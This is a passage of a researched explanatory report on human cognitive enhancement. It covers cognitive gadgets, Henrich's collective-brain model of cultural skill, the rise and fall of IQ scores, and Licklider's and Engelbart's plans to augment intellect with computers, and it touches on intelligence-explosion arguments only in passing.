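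A delay in benefits can't explain the abacus result, because the Gujarat researchers tested children every year for three years and the abacus group never did reliably better at reasoning. The two trials are compatible, because the German program enlarged spatial working memory and the abacus lessons did not. The sceptics' dispute with Berger and colleagues is therefore about whether a larger working memory improves reasoning. One trial in one city, even a careful one, is not enough to outweigh the rest of the literature on that question.

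## Inherited ways of thinking: cognitive gadgets and the collective brain

A child who takes abacus lessons already knows how to watch a teacher, copy her hand movements and work out what she wants. Many psychologists think that evolution gave children these abilities. Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, argues in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) that children learn them from other people. If she is right, people get some of the abilities they use to learn tools from their culture, which would be a stronger precedent for self-improving intelligence than writing or numerals.

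### Learning to imitate

Heyes calls these learned mechanisms cognitive gadgets. Her main examples are imitation, language and mind-reading (working out what other people believe and want). She compares them with reading. Nobody is born with a mechanism for reading, yet practised readers have one, with its own patch of visual cortex. Someone who didn't know that writing is a recent invention could easily mistake reading for an instinct.

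To copy a smile, a baby has to match the face she sees with movements of her own face, which she can feel but not see. Some psychologists conclude that the brain inherits a mechanism for this matching. According to *The Cultural Evolution of Human Nature*, a review of Heyes's work, she instead explains imitation by "associative sequence learning". When a baby watches her own hand close, she sees the movement as her brain sends the command for it, and her brain links the two, much as a dog learns to expect food at the sound of a tin opener. Adults supply the links for the face when they smile back at her. Once she has enough links, she can copy a new series of movements by using those links in order.

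If experience forms these links, different experience should change them. When someone watches another person move an index finger, the muscles of their own index finger become slightly easier to activate. In 2007 Caroline Catmur, Vincent Walsh and Heyes measured this effect by stimulating volunteers' brains with magnetic pulses, then trained the volunteers to move their little finger whenever they saw an index finger move, and the other way round. After the training, watching an index finger move primed the little finger instead. Inborn links ought to be harder to reverse, although the experiment shows only that training can change the links in adults, not how babies first acquire them.

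### What newborns can do

The best-known evidence against Heyes comes from newborns. In 1977 Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that babies two to three weeks old stuck out their tongues and opened their mouths after an adult did. Babies that young have had little chance to learn to imitate. But in 2016 Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues tested 106 infants repeatedly during their first nine weeks and found no reliable copying of any gesture. Meltzoff and others reanalysed the data and argued that the infants had copied tongue movements after all, and that the testing conditions had been poor. Even if they are right, copying tongue movements is weak evidence for a general ability to imitate, since babies also stick out their tongues at flashing lights.

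Older infants copy more than they need to. *Biological adaptations for cultural transmission?* describes experiments in which infants watched an adult tap a box before opening it, and tapped it too, although the tapping made no difference. Defenders of an inborn tendency to copy think evolution should have produced this behaviour, because a child who copies pointless steps will also copy useful steps whose purpose she can't yet see. But by the time a child is old enough for such a test, adults have spent many months encouraging her to imitate them, so we can't tell from the behaviour alone whether she inherited the tendency.

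The evidence on mind-reading is also divided. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon found that fifteen-month-olds looked longer, as if surprised, when a person reached for a toy in its new hiding place without having seen anyone move it. They took this to mean that infants understand false beliefs, but attempts to repeat such results have had mixed success. In 2009 Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas reported on deaf adults in Nicaragua who had grown up with a new sign language with few words for thinking and knowing. These adults were worse than younger signers at predicting what a mistaken person would do, and improved as they learned the words. This fits Heyes's view, since decades of ordinary social life had apparently not been enough to teach them the skill.

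Heyes is most cautious about language. According to the review, she is reluctant to give a final verdict because she is not a specialist, though she presents evidence against the linguist Noam Chomsky's view that language requires an inborn module. Chomsky's followers point out that children master intricate grammar from speech that contains few explicit grammar lessons.

Heyes accepts that genes matter. *The cultural evolution of teaching* describes a "genetic starter kit" that makes people more tolerant of one another, more attentive to others and more motivated to learn from them. It also includes stronger associative learning and better control of attention. These adaptations help with every kind of social learning, from finding food to using tools. The disagreement is about whether genetic evolution also produced mechanisms specifically for imitating, reading minds or speaking. Her case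 seems strongest for imitation, because she can explain how people learn it and has shown that training changes it.

According to Heyes, much of human intelligence lies inside the brain, but culture put it there. This contradicts the view that the brain has stayed the same while only its surroundings improved, and it is an example of learning that improves the ability to learn. But it does not clearly favour Chollet. *Cognitive novelties, informational form, and structural-causal explanations* explains that Heyes thinks only small changes to an ape-like mind were needed to start the process. If so, new mental programs on slightly altered hardware produced an enormous gain in ability, which is what those who expect an intelligence explosion think could happen in a machine. People, however, have to rebuild the programs in each child over many years, and no one designed them.

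### The collective brain

Anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Michael Muthukrishna look for the source of human ability in the connections between people. In *Innovation in the collective brain* (Muthukrishna and Henrich, 2016), they argue that societies act as collective brains, and that an invention doesn't depend on one heroic genius, just as a thought doesn't depend on one neuron.

Muthukrishna and Henrich trace innovations to luck, new combinations of old ideas, and small improvements. Percy Spencer got the idea for the microwave oven after radar equipment melted a chocolate bar in his pocket. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace arrived separately at natural selection after both had read Thomas Malthus's essays on population and travelled widely among islands. At least 22 people had invented incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan made theirs a commercial success.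 Muthukrishna and Henrich acknowledge that these are selected cases and that nobody has analysed a random sample of innovations.

Muthukrishna and Henrich also discuss Einstein, whom Crivello cited as proof that brains matter at the research frontier. At the patent office, Einstein evaluated electrical devices, including some for synchronising clocks, and clocks later appeared in his thought experiments. He also travelled regularly and befriended leading scientists. These experiences help explain where his ideas came from, but other patent clerks saw similar applications without discovering relativity. Muthukrishna and Henrich accept that individual differences matter within a society, but argue that differences between societies in the rate of invention come mostly from the network.

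What people learn from others also affects which solutions they can see. Muthukrishna and Henrich illustrate this with an experiment in which researchers put honey in holes drilled in logs. Chimpanzees from communities that used sticks for dipping made sticks and extracted the honey. Those from other communities failed even when the researchers left a stick in the hole, and some threw it away.

### Why more learners help

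The mathematics behind the collective brain comes from Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*. He wanted to explain how a people could lose useful skills. Suppose the skill is making fishing nets:

1. Each person in a pool of N learners has some level of skill.
2. Everyone in the next generation tries to copy the best net-maker.
3. Most fall short. The typical copy is worse than the original by an amount α, which is larger for skills that are harder to learn.
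4. A few do better than the person they copied, through a lucky mistake or an experiment. A number β measures how widely the copies scatter.
5. The best of the new net-makers becomes the one whom the following generation copies.

The average skill then changes in each generation by

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here ln N is the natural logarithm of N, and 0.577 is a mathematical constant that comes from the shape of the curve Henrich chose for the scatter.

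For example, let the average skill be 50 points, α be 8 and β be 1. In a pool of 4,000, the best net-maker will be about 8.3 points above the average, at 58.3. The average copy falls 7.4 points short of that, slightly less than α because the lucky few pull the average up. The next generation therefore averages 50.9, and the craft has improved. In a pool of 800, the best net-maker is likely to reach only 56.7, so the next generation averages 49.3 and the craft declines. An easier skill, with α at 5, improves in both pools:

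| | 4,000 learners | 800 learners |
|---|---|---|
| Average skill now | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Best person to copy | 58.3 | 56.7 |
| Next average, hard skill (α = 8) | 50.9 | 49.3 |
| Next average, easy skill (α = 5) | 53.9 | 52.3 |

A skill survives if N exceeds e^(α/β − 0.577). With these numbers, the hard skill needs about 1,670 learners and the easy one about 83. A shrinking population can therefore lose its most difficult crafts while its simple ones continue to improve.

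Larger populations bring rapidly diminishing returns. Doubling the pool from 4,000 to 8,000 learners raises the gain on the hard skill from 0.9 to 1.6 points per generation, but the next 0.7 points would require 16,000 learners. α is also unlikely to stay fixed, because a craft becomes harder to copy as it gets more complicated. Progress should therefore eventually stall unless people also become better at passing skills on. Muthukrishna and Henrich think that teaching, writing and print have helped people do this.

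If people copy their parents part of the time instead of always copying the best person, average skill changes more slowly but the threshold stays the same. If they copy only their parents, average skill doesn't change and population size makes no difference.

### Did Tasmania lose its tools?

Henrich built the model to explain Tasmania's small toolkit. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut the island off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs, spear-throwers and sewn bark canoes.

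The clearest evidence of loss comes from bone tools. At the Rocky Cape site, people left three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago, and fifteen for every bone tool 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared from the record about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones had also disappeared by about 3,800 years ago, although the archaeologist Everett Bassett argues that the earlier fish bones may have come from the stomachs of seals.

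Henrich started from the archaeologist Rhys Jones's estimate that about 4,000 people lived in Tasmania at European contact. After leaving out children and older people and allowing for separate men's and women's crafts, he arrived at about 800 learners for a typical skill. Stone tools became somewhat finer while bone tools disappeared, as the model predicts when a population shrinks.

Some archaeologists suggested that the Tasmanians stopped making things they didn't need. Henrich answered by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, which has a similar windy coastal climate and similar prey. People there used nets, barbed spears and bone-tipped arrows. Making the arrows took fourteen steps and seven tools. The Fuegians also had regular contact with larger groups to the north.

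The comparison is evidence against climate as the explanation, but other researchers dispute that there was a general loss. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* cites a review of the archaeological record which found that Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but went on to make more complex things, including clothes and canoes. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) criticised the model more broadly in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They argued that it assumes people can identify and copy the most skilled person, and that the link with population size disappears if people copy only their parents, a random person or the majority. Leiden University's summary of their paper, *Population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016), adds that the Tasmanian record conflicts with the model's predictions.

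In their reply, *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues pointed out that the 2004 model had already covered copying from parents, and that any tendency to copy more successful people is enough to restore the effect of population size. They cited evidence that foragers learn first from their parents and then from others who do better. But they left Tasmania for a separate paper and said that the theory depends little on it. That may be true, but Tasmania was the case the theory was meant to explain. The long delay is also a problem, because bone tools survived for at least 6,000 years after the sea cut the island off. The model allows for gradual decline, but so do many other explanations.

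### Islands, farmers and foragers

Islands in the Pacific offer a better test because there are many of them and their populations vary greatly. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared them in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010) and found that, around the time of early European contact, smaller populations had simpler gear for fishing and gathering shellfish. According to a newspaper column by the science writer Matt Ridley, they measured complexity by counting each tool's working parts, so a stick for prying clams off a reef scored 1 and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever scored 16. The sample contained only ten groups, the largest being Hawaii, with 275,000 people. Muthukrishna and Henrich add that islands in closer contact with others also had more tools and more complex ones.

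Results from other societies are less consistent. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that, among 40 farming and herding peoples, larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complex ones. Mark Collard, who led this study, was also one of the critics in 2016, so he was probably not opposed to the idea from the start. Among hunter-gatherers, however, the risk of running out of food predicts toolkits better than population density does, according to *Expanding the causal menu*. The same article cites a count by Collard's team, which found that more than two-thirds of the tests so far had failed to support the population hypothesis.

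Henrich and his allies respond that the negative studies used the wrong population figure. The model's N is the number of people who learn from one another, which may be much larger than one tribe's census count if that tribe often meets its neighbours. This is a fair reading of the model, and Henrich had made the point in 2004. It also makes the theory harder to refute, since testing it requires measuring contact between groups, which few old records allow.

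### Fishing nets and paper planes

Experimenters can control who learns from whom. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of two to sixteen people play a computer game. Players saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, then made their own over several rounds while learning from one another. Larger groups lost less of what they had seen, improved on it more often, and were more likely to keep making both tools. Muthukrishna and colleagues started with a generation of experts and found that learners with fewer people to copy lost skill faster and ended at a lower level.

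In another experiment, people folded paper planes and tried to make them fly farther, with one, two or four earlier planes to learn from. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports that, of the three conditions, only the one with a single plane to copy led to better planes over the generations. Planes improved about as much when people worked alone. Larger groups produced better planes to learn from, but people did not make use of them. The researchers suspected that seeing several examples at once had overloaded the learners' working memory.

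Muthukrishna and Henrich accept that group size matters little for a task that people can easily master by trial and error, and making a paper plane may be such a task. But the result also exposes a weakness in the model, which assumes that learners find the best example and copy it. Having more experts doesn't help if learners can't tell whom to follow or can't take in what they see. Group size can matter a great deal for difficult skills, but researchers have not shown that it explains the broad course of prehistory.

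### Kasparov against the World

In 1999 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, played an online game that anyone could join against him. Thousands of players discussed each position in a forum and voted on the next move, with advice from four strong young players. Kasparov won after 62 moves. In his reply to Chollet, which MIRI published, Yudkowsky cites this game as evidence against the idea that intelligence adds up across a crowd, since one brain beat thousands of times as much brain matter. He attributes this to human speech, which conveys too little information too slowly to join many brains into one good thinker.

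The game shows that adding people is a poor substitute for talent and practice on some tasks. Chess suits Yudkowsky's point because each turn calls for one decision, so the players can't divide the work as the builders of an aircraft can. A majority vote can also override the best player's suggestion, whereas in Henrich's model everyone copies the best. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) argue in *What makes us smart* that crowds become wise through institutions such as courts and science, which determine how people pool their judgements. A vote among strangers pools judgements more crudely than these institutions do.

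The crowd also played far better than its average member could have. Most amateurs would have lost to Kasparov much sooner, and he said afterwards that he had never put so much effort into a game. Kasparov was also a product of the collective brain, since he had learned from trainers and from generations of recorded games. The contest therefore compared two ways of using shared knowledge, by a crowd and by one highly trained person. It is little evidence of whether he could have become so good alone, and one game can't show how a group's skill changes over generations.

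### What the network can and cannot do

Henrich assumes that all human groups have the same inborn abilities and thinks that evolution shaped their capacity for social learning. In his model, differences in technology depend on how many people learn from one another and how well they copy. This is close to Chollet's claim that most human intelligence lies in civilisation, but Henrich adds an equation for how the gains arise.

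Larger groups may also develop more efficient languages, which would reduce copying errors and let the groups sustain more difficult skills. Muthukrishna and Henrich compared eleven European languages and found that those with more speakers came closer to an efficient arrangement in which short words carry little information and long words carry more (a correlation of 0.83). They call the result preliminary, and they couldn't rule out an effect of second-language speakers.

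Yudkowsky's machines would differ from this network mainly in how they copy. People pass on skills with some loss, while a program can copy what it knows exactly. In Henrich's model, exact copying sets both α and β to zero, so a population of perfect copiers neither loses skills nor improves them. It would need deliberate experiments to produce variation, and could then copy each success exactly to every member.

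## Rising and falling IQ scores: the Flynn effect

Henrich's model describes how well a population makes nets or arrows. IQ tests measure something closer to general capacity, such as finding the rule behind a series of shapes, and people take them without tools that solve the problems for them. Over the twentieth century, average scores rose by nearly 30 points. If reasoning improved by close to that much, this is the largest known case of a changed environment raising what people can do in their heads. No explosion followed, and in several countries scores have since stopped rising or begun to fall.

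### How Flynn found the rise

A raw score on an IQ test means little until the publisher compares it with other people's. The publisher gives a new test to a large, representative sample of the population and sets the sample's average at 100 and its standard deviation at 15, so that about two-thirds of the sample score between 85 and 115. Everyone who takes the test later is scored against that sample. The publisher periodically revises the test and sets the average of a new sample at 100 again, which hides any change in the population's average performance between versions.

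James Flynn, of the University of Otago in New Zealand, got round this in the 1980s in two ways, which *To g or Not to g?* (Giangrande, Womack and colleagues, 2026) describes. One is to give the same people an old and a new version of a test. Suppose a group averages 100 on a version normed this year and 107.5 on one normed 25 years ago. The group is average by today's norms but 7.5 points above the average of 25 years ago, so the population has gained three points per decade. The other way is to give one unchanged test to successive generations. The first method can mislead if the new version differs in content, and the second if the kind of people taking the test changes.

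Psychologists had noticed rising scores by the middle of the century but mostly attributed them to sampling error. In 1987 Flynn showed that in country after country the current generation outscored the last by 9 to 20 points, as he and the economist William Dickens write in the summary of their paper (Flynn and Dickens (2001), *Heritability Estimates Versus Large Environmental Effects*). Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray named the effect after him in *The Bell Curve* (1994).

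### Which abilities rose, and when

Pietschnig and Voracek (2015), in *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, pooled 271 samples from 31 countries, covering almost four million people tested between 1909 and 2013. They distinguished fluid ability, which is the ability to solve problems that need almost no prior knowledge, from crystallized ability, which draws on knowledge such as vocabulary. Full-scale IQ averages several kinds of test.

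| Ability | Gain per decade, whole period | Gain per decade, latest period |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid | 4.1 points | 2.2 (1985–2013) |
| Full-scale | 2.8 points | 2.3 (since the mid-1970s) |
| Crystallized | 2.1 points | 0.4 (1987–2011) |

Scores on spatial tests, such as mentally rotating a shape, rose by 3.0 points per decade. Fluid ability rose about twice as fast as crystallized ability. This is surprising because psychologists designed fluid tests to depend as little as possible on what people have learned.

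IQ scores rose unevenly. Full-scale scores gained 0.8 points per decade in the early twentieth century, 7.2 from the 1920s to the mid-1930s, 2.1 from the mid-1930s to 1947, and 3.0 from 1947 to 1976. About nine in ten samples showed a gain, but individual results ranged from a loss of 0.76 points a year to a gain of 1.98. Adults gained more than children on fluid and spatial tests.

### Proposed causes

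Increased schooling would explain why scores on knowledge tests rose and why adults, whose years of schooling had increased more than children's, gained more. But it does not easily explain why scores rose most on the tests least related to school lessons, and Pietschnig and Voracek cite research in which substantial gains remained after adjusting for education.

If better food and health raised IQ scores, that could help explain why the annual gain fell from 0.72 to 0.21 points during the Second World War, although Pietschnig and Voracek did not test this directly. Better nutrition should also help the worst-fed people most and so narrow the spread of scores, and some studies have found such narrowing. Better schooling for weak pupils would narrow it too. In Denmark, low scorers gained most between the 1950s and the 1980s. According to *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training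 in the Nordic Countries*, the researchers who found this credited schools that concentrate on weak pupils.

Children in small families may get more attention from adults. One calculation for Iowa put the effect of shrinking families at about 1.4 points per decade, and *The Effect of Paternal Age on Offspring Intelligence and Personality* cites a study that attributed part of the rise among Norwegian conscripts to the decline of large families. However, Pietschnig and Voracek found larger gains in countries with higher birth rates, though a national birth rate is a crude measure of family size. Exposure to screens and gadgets seems an even weaker explanation. Scores rose fastest before television, they rose by about 1.8 points a year in rural Kenya between 1984 and 1998, and expert video-game players did no better than other people on Raven's matrices.

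Flynn and Dickens tentatively proposed that modern life gives people more practice in abstract thinking. They observed that after 1950, American and British gains were small or absent on material close to school reading and arithmetic but very large on problems people had to work out on the spot. They suggested that jobs now required more initiative, leisure was more mentally demanding, and parents took children's questions more seriously.

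One test on which scores have risen a lot asks what two things have in common. For a dog and a rabbit, "both are animals" earns credit and "dogs chase rabbits" does not. Rakmat, the villager who told Luria that the log belonged with the hammer, saw and hatchet, would have scored badly. Some of the rise may therefore come from a habit of classifying, which his neighbours picked up in a year or two of schooling.

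### What an extra year of school adds

People who stay in school longer have higher IQs, but clever children also tend to stay in school longer. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob published a meta-analysis restricted to studies that tried to separate the two explanations. It covered 142 estimates from 42 data sets and more than 600,000 people, as *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer’s disease* reports. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* gives the result for each of its three research designs:

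1. Schools admit children by date of birth, so two children a few weeks apart in age can differ by a whole year of schooling. Comparing children on either side of the cut-off gave a gain of 5.23 points for a year of school.
2. Governments sometimes raise the school-leaving age. Comparing people who had to stay on with people who had not gave 2.06 points per extra year.
3. Some studies tested the same people before and after they took different amounts of education, and adjusted for the earlier score. These gave 1.20 points per extra year.

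An example of the second design is a Norwegian reform that raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine. Districts adopted it at different times between 1955 and 1972, more or less at random, so researchers could compare how young men from early and late districts scored on army tests at 19. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* reports that, among more than 100,000 men, each extra year of schooling added an estimated 3.7 IQ points.

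The third design is the weakest. An IQ test measures ability imperfectly, so adjusting for an early score removes only part of the difference in ability between people who go to university and people who do not. The rest can be mistaken for an effect of university. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability* finds a smaller effect of higher education once it allows for this error, and casts doubt on whether there is any.

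The 5.23-point estimate can't be multiplied by twelve years of school, because the estimates come from different stages of schooling and shrink as pupils get older. Six extra years at about two points each would add 12 points, less than half of the century's rise. Even so, these estimates are much stronger evidence that education raises test scores than the comparisons available to Luria or Greenfield. They also fit the Vai study, in which schooling was associated with better performance on general tests but literacy without schooling was not.

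### Did general ability rise?

Something in the comparison between generations must be misleading. Taken literally, a gain of nearly 30 points means the average person of 1909 would score little more than 70 on today's norms, close to the level at which doctors consider a diagnosis of intellectual disability. Yet people in 1909 ran businesses, railways and governments.

Psychologists analyze these changes in scores using g, a statistical summary of the tendency for people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. Tests that follow g closely have a high g loading. If g alone had risen, scores on each test should have risen in proportion to its g loading. Researchers can also check whether a test works the same way for two generations, which is called measurement invariance. It holds if a person born in 1920 and a person born in 1970 with the same underlying ability can expect the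 same score on every part of the test. If the younger person can expect a higher score on some parts, higher scores on those parts don't prove higher ability.

In 2004 Jelte Wicherts and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to several sets of scores. Dickens (2008), in slides titled *What is g?*, reports that they easily rejected the idea that a rise in g alone explains the gains. One reason may be that later generations guess where earlier ones left a blank, which would raise their multiple-choice scores without any better reasoning. Pietschnig and Voracek describe studies in which guessing explained part of the rise, but substantial gains remained after researchers controlled for it.

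Pietschnig and Voracek concluded that the gains were not in general ability, or g. Their evidence depends partly on their decision to count crystallized tests as the closest to g and fluid tests as the furthest from it. Flynn held that fluid tests are the better guide to g, and on that view scores rose most on the tests that best measure it.

Giangrande and colleagues studied this question using records of 1,187 twins from Louisville, Kentucky, tested between the ages of 7 and 15 from 1957 to 1999. The children took three successive versions of the same test battery, so both of Flynn's methods could be used on one sample. Scores on a general factor rose by 3.1 points per decade, but on eight of the eleven subtests the gain was larger or smaller than the subtest's loading on that factor would predict. Scores tended to rise more than predicted on puzzles with pictures and blocks, and less on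 tests of vocabulary and information. The deviations were small to moderate, and the model with a single general factor fitted the data rather poorly, so that factor may not be the right standard for judging the gains.

Critics call gains that do not follow g "hollow". Giangrande and colleagues reply that g is a statistical construct and should not be equated with intelligence. Brain injury and iodine deficiency also lower scores in patterns that do not match g, but that harm is still considered real. Dickens makes a similar point with basketball in his 2007 draft *What is g?*. If every game were twice as long, players would train for stamina, and their endurance would improve far more than their shooting. The gains would not match the pattern of general basketball ability, but the players would be better, "particularly under the new rules".

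The basketball comparison shows why the gains can be real without being fully general. Today's test-takers have probably become better at the kinds of abstract problems that school and work reward, and this helps them on IQ tests. That ability is much broader than the Vai letter-writers' skill at explaining a game, but it doesn't show that people became 30 points better at learning whatever they might need to learn.

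### A loop with a finite total

The size of the rise was hard to reconcile with twin studies, which find that genes explain most of the differences in adult IQ. In 1973 the psychologist Arthur Jensen had used such studies to argue that environment alone could hardly explain the gap between the average scores of black and white Americans. The same reasoning applies to the gap between generations. If environment accounts for 25% of the variance in IQ, improving a person's environment by one standard deviation raises their IQ by only half a standard deviation, or 7.5 points. A gain of 20 points would therefore require the average family to live in surroundings better than those of about 99.6% of families a generation earlier.

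Dickens and Flynn's answer was that ability also shapes environment. A child who is slightly better at basketball enjoys it more, plays more, gets picked for the team and receives coaching, and so ends up far better. A child who finds school a little easier reads more and joins a harder class. Studies of twins credit all this to genes, because separated twins with the same genes tend to seek out similar surroundings. Dickens puts the idea into two equations:

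M(t) = aG + bE(t)

E(t) = cM(t−1) + e(t)

M is measured ability, G is genetic endowment and E is environment. The constant c measures how much a person's earlier ability improves the environment they end up in, and e is any outside influence, such as a new school. A lasting outside improvement of size e first raises ability by be. That improves the environment by bce, which raises ability by a further b²ce, and so on. The total gain in ability is be/(1 − bc) if bc is below 1. The product bc is the feedback factor k for this loop.

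Society adds a second loop, which Flynn and Dickens call the social multiplier. Other people are the most important part of anyone's environment. When average performance rises, employers, friends and relatives expect more, and people improve to meet those expectations. The average ability of the population therefore also feeds into E, with strength s. For a change that reaches everyone, the feedback factor becomes b(c + s).

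Suppose that environment is measured in the same units as IQ, and that b is 0.5, c is 1 and s is 0.6. If the environment improves permanently by 8 points, about half a standard deviation, k is 0.5 when the change affects one child and 0.8 when it affects the whole population.

| Round | Total gain, one child | Total gain, whole population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 9.8 |
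| 5 | 7.8 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 17.9 |
| Limit | 8.0 | 20.0 |

The same improvement raises one child's IQ by 8 points and a whole generation's by 20. Without feedback, a 20-point gain would have required an improvement of 40, the implausible figure from Jensen's reasoning. If the child's advantage lasts only one round, as when a good preschool programme ends, the 4 points shrink to 2, then 1, then 0.5. The model can therefore explain both the fading effects of such programmes and the large gains between generations.

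The finite total is an assumption Dickens makes about the constants, not something he and Flynn discovered. In the example, raising s from 0.6 to 1 would make k equal to 1, and scores would then climb by 4 points per round without limit.

Some evidence supports the loop between ability and environment. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* used genetic variants associated with schooling and with intelligence to estimate how each affects the other. It found that each raises the other by similar amounts, with a year of school adding about 0.16 standard deviations, or 2.4 points, to IQ. The method assumes that the variants affect the outcome only through the trait they are linked to, which is hard to guarantee. Genes also explain more of the differences in IQ as people grow older and choose more of their own surroundings, as the model predicts.

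Evidence for the social multiplier is thinner, and Pietschnig and Voracek found no direct test of it by 2015. The rise in scores cannot test it either, because researchers see only the total gain, not what triggered it. A 20-point rise could come from an improvement of 8 with a k of 0.8, of 20 with a k of 0.5, or of 40 with no loop. The economist's model shows only that modest causes could have produced the rise.

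### Brothers in Norway

Norway's army tested almost every young man for decades. In *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018), Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg of the Ragnar Frisch Centre in Oslo used the scores of men born between 1962 and 1991, linked to family registers. Average scores rose among men born up to around 1975 and fell among those born later.

Some researchers had blamed such declines on changes in who has children. According to the Nordic review, Edward Dutton and Richard Lynn suggested this for Finland, where conscripts' scores rose from 1988 to 1997 and then fell. If less able parents were having more children, the national average would fall, but younger brothers would not score lower than older ones, because they have the same parents. Bratsberg and Rogeberg therefore compared brothers, and found the rise, the turning point and the decline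 within families.

Younger brothers tend to score a little lower than older ones, as Marginal Revolution's *Is the reversal of the Flynn Effect environmental?* (2018) mentions. Their fathers are also older when they are born and pass on more new mutations, and *The Effect of Paternal Age* considers whether this could have contributed to the Scandinavian decline. But both patterns held equally for brothers born in the 1960s and the 1980s, so neither can explain why scores rose and then fell.

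The result rules out changes in the population's genetic make-up as the main cause of either the rise or the fall in scores. It also counts against immigration, and against marriages between more distantly related people, which some had proposed as a cause of the rise. In a plain-language account, *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (2019), Bratsberg and Rogeberg add that low-scoring men were having fewer children than others. The comparison leaves open any cause that can change between one brother's childhood and the next, including schools, health, reading habits and the test itself, and Bratsberg and Rogeberg do not claim to know which one it was.

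### Is the fall a fall in ability?

*The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish men born between 1940 and 2000, cites one review that found declines in seven European countries and a later synthesis that found them in thirteen countries on four continents. American evidence is mixed. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (2024) examined a new edition of the main adult IQ test and found a much smaller rise than the three points per decade that had been usual in the United States. In 2023 Elizabeth Dworak and colleagues reported that, among nearly 400,000 American adults who took an online test between 2006 and 2018, scores fell on verbal reasoning, matrices and number series but rose on mental rotation. The participants were volunteers, so the kind of person taking the test may have changed. Dworak's team also warned against treating changes in scores as proof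 that a generation is more or less intelligent.

The doubts about whether the rise was real apply equally to the fall. In Norway the sharpest drops, from the mid-1990s, were in arithmetic and vocabulary. According to one explanation reported in the Nordic review, people now leave calculation to digital devices, and the vocabulary test contains outdated words. A recent study of Norwegian conscripts suggests that changes in how the test works, together with people specialising in different abilities, may explain the trends better than a change in intelligence itself. Giangrande and colleagues also favour specialisation to explain uneven gains, but their data end in 1999 and do not cover the later fall.

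If the fall is partly real, the Dickens and Flynn model can explain it without a dramatic cause, because the social multiplier also amplifies declines. With the constants used above, a lasting deterioration of only 2 points in everyone's surroundings would eventually lower the average by 5 points. A k above 1 would be harder to reconcile with the record, because the gains slowed in the 1970s and in some countries turned into losses.

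## Engelbart and Licklider's plan to amplify human intellect

From the late 1950s, a few American researchers set out to make people better at solving problems by joining them to computers. One of them, the engineer Douglas Engelbart, also wanted the gains to build on one another, so he planned for his team to make tools for its own work and then use them to make better tools. He had money, gifted staff and ideas decades ahead of their time, but his laboratory fell apart in the 1970s.

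### Getting ready to think

In 1957 the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider looked for a study of how scientists and engineers spend their working hours and found none, so he tracked his own that spring and summer. At first, keeping the record was his main activity, so he made it less detailed. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) reported that about 85% of his "thinking" time had gone into getting into a position to think.

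Licklider once needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against noise. No two experimenters had measured the noise the same way. He spent several hours converting their results to a common measure, and then needed only a few seconds to see what he wanted to know. He was embarrassed to find that he often chose problems by how much clerical work they involved rather than by whether he could solve them.

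The 85% figure comes from Licklider observing himself, and he hoped it was not typical but feared it was. The line between preparing to think and thinking is also blurred, since people have ideas while they plot graphs. Still, his record suggests how much routine work a machine might take over. It also suggests a limit, because a machine that did all the preparation would not speed up the other 15%.

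Licklider proposed a close partnership between people and computers, which he compared to that between a fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. People would set goals, form hypotheses and judge results, while the computer would turn the hypotheses into models, test them against data and draw the graphs. In 1960, someone with a problem typically explained it to a programmer, waited days for a turn on the machine and received a long sheet of numbers. Licklider remarked that a commander who worked this way would find the battle over before he reached the second step of his plan. He wanted computers to respond quickly enough to help people work out what to ask.

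Licklider thought that the partnership between people and computers would probably be temporary, because machines might one day outdo the brain at most kinds of thinking. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily important thinking alone before 1980. That left about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or 500. He expected those years to be the most creative in intellectual history.

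Computers were too expensive for each person to have one, so Licklider wanted many people to use the same machine at once, which is known as time-sharing. He soon had money for this as the first director of the computing office at the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO* (Kita, 2003) describes how his idea of a "network of thinking centers" helped lead to the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet.

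### The person and the tools as one system

Engelbart was inspired by an article he read in 1945, while he was a naval radar operator in the Philippines. In it, the American scientist Vannevar Bush described an imaginary desk that would let people link documents stored on microfilm. According to the Computer History Museum's obituary of Engelbart, he later realised that a computer could do this better and decided to make building such a system his life's work.

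Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report for the US Air Force, argued that people already think with a great deal of help, which he divided into four kinds:

1. Artifacts are physical objects, including those for handling symbols, such as pencils and typewriters.
2. Language is the set of concepts into which a person divides the world, with the symbols that stand for them.
3. Methodology covers the methods and strategies with which a person tackles a problem.
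4. Training makes a person skilled enough to use the other three.

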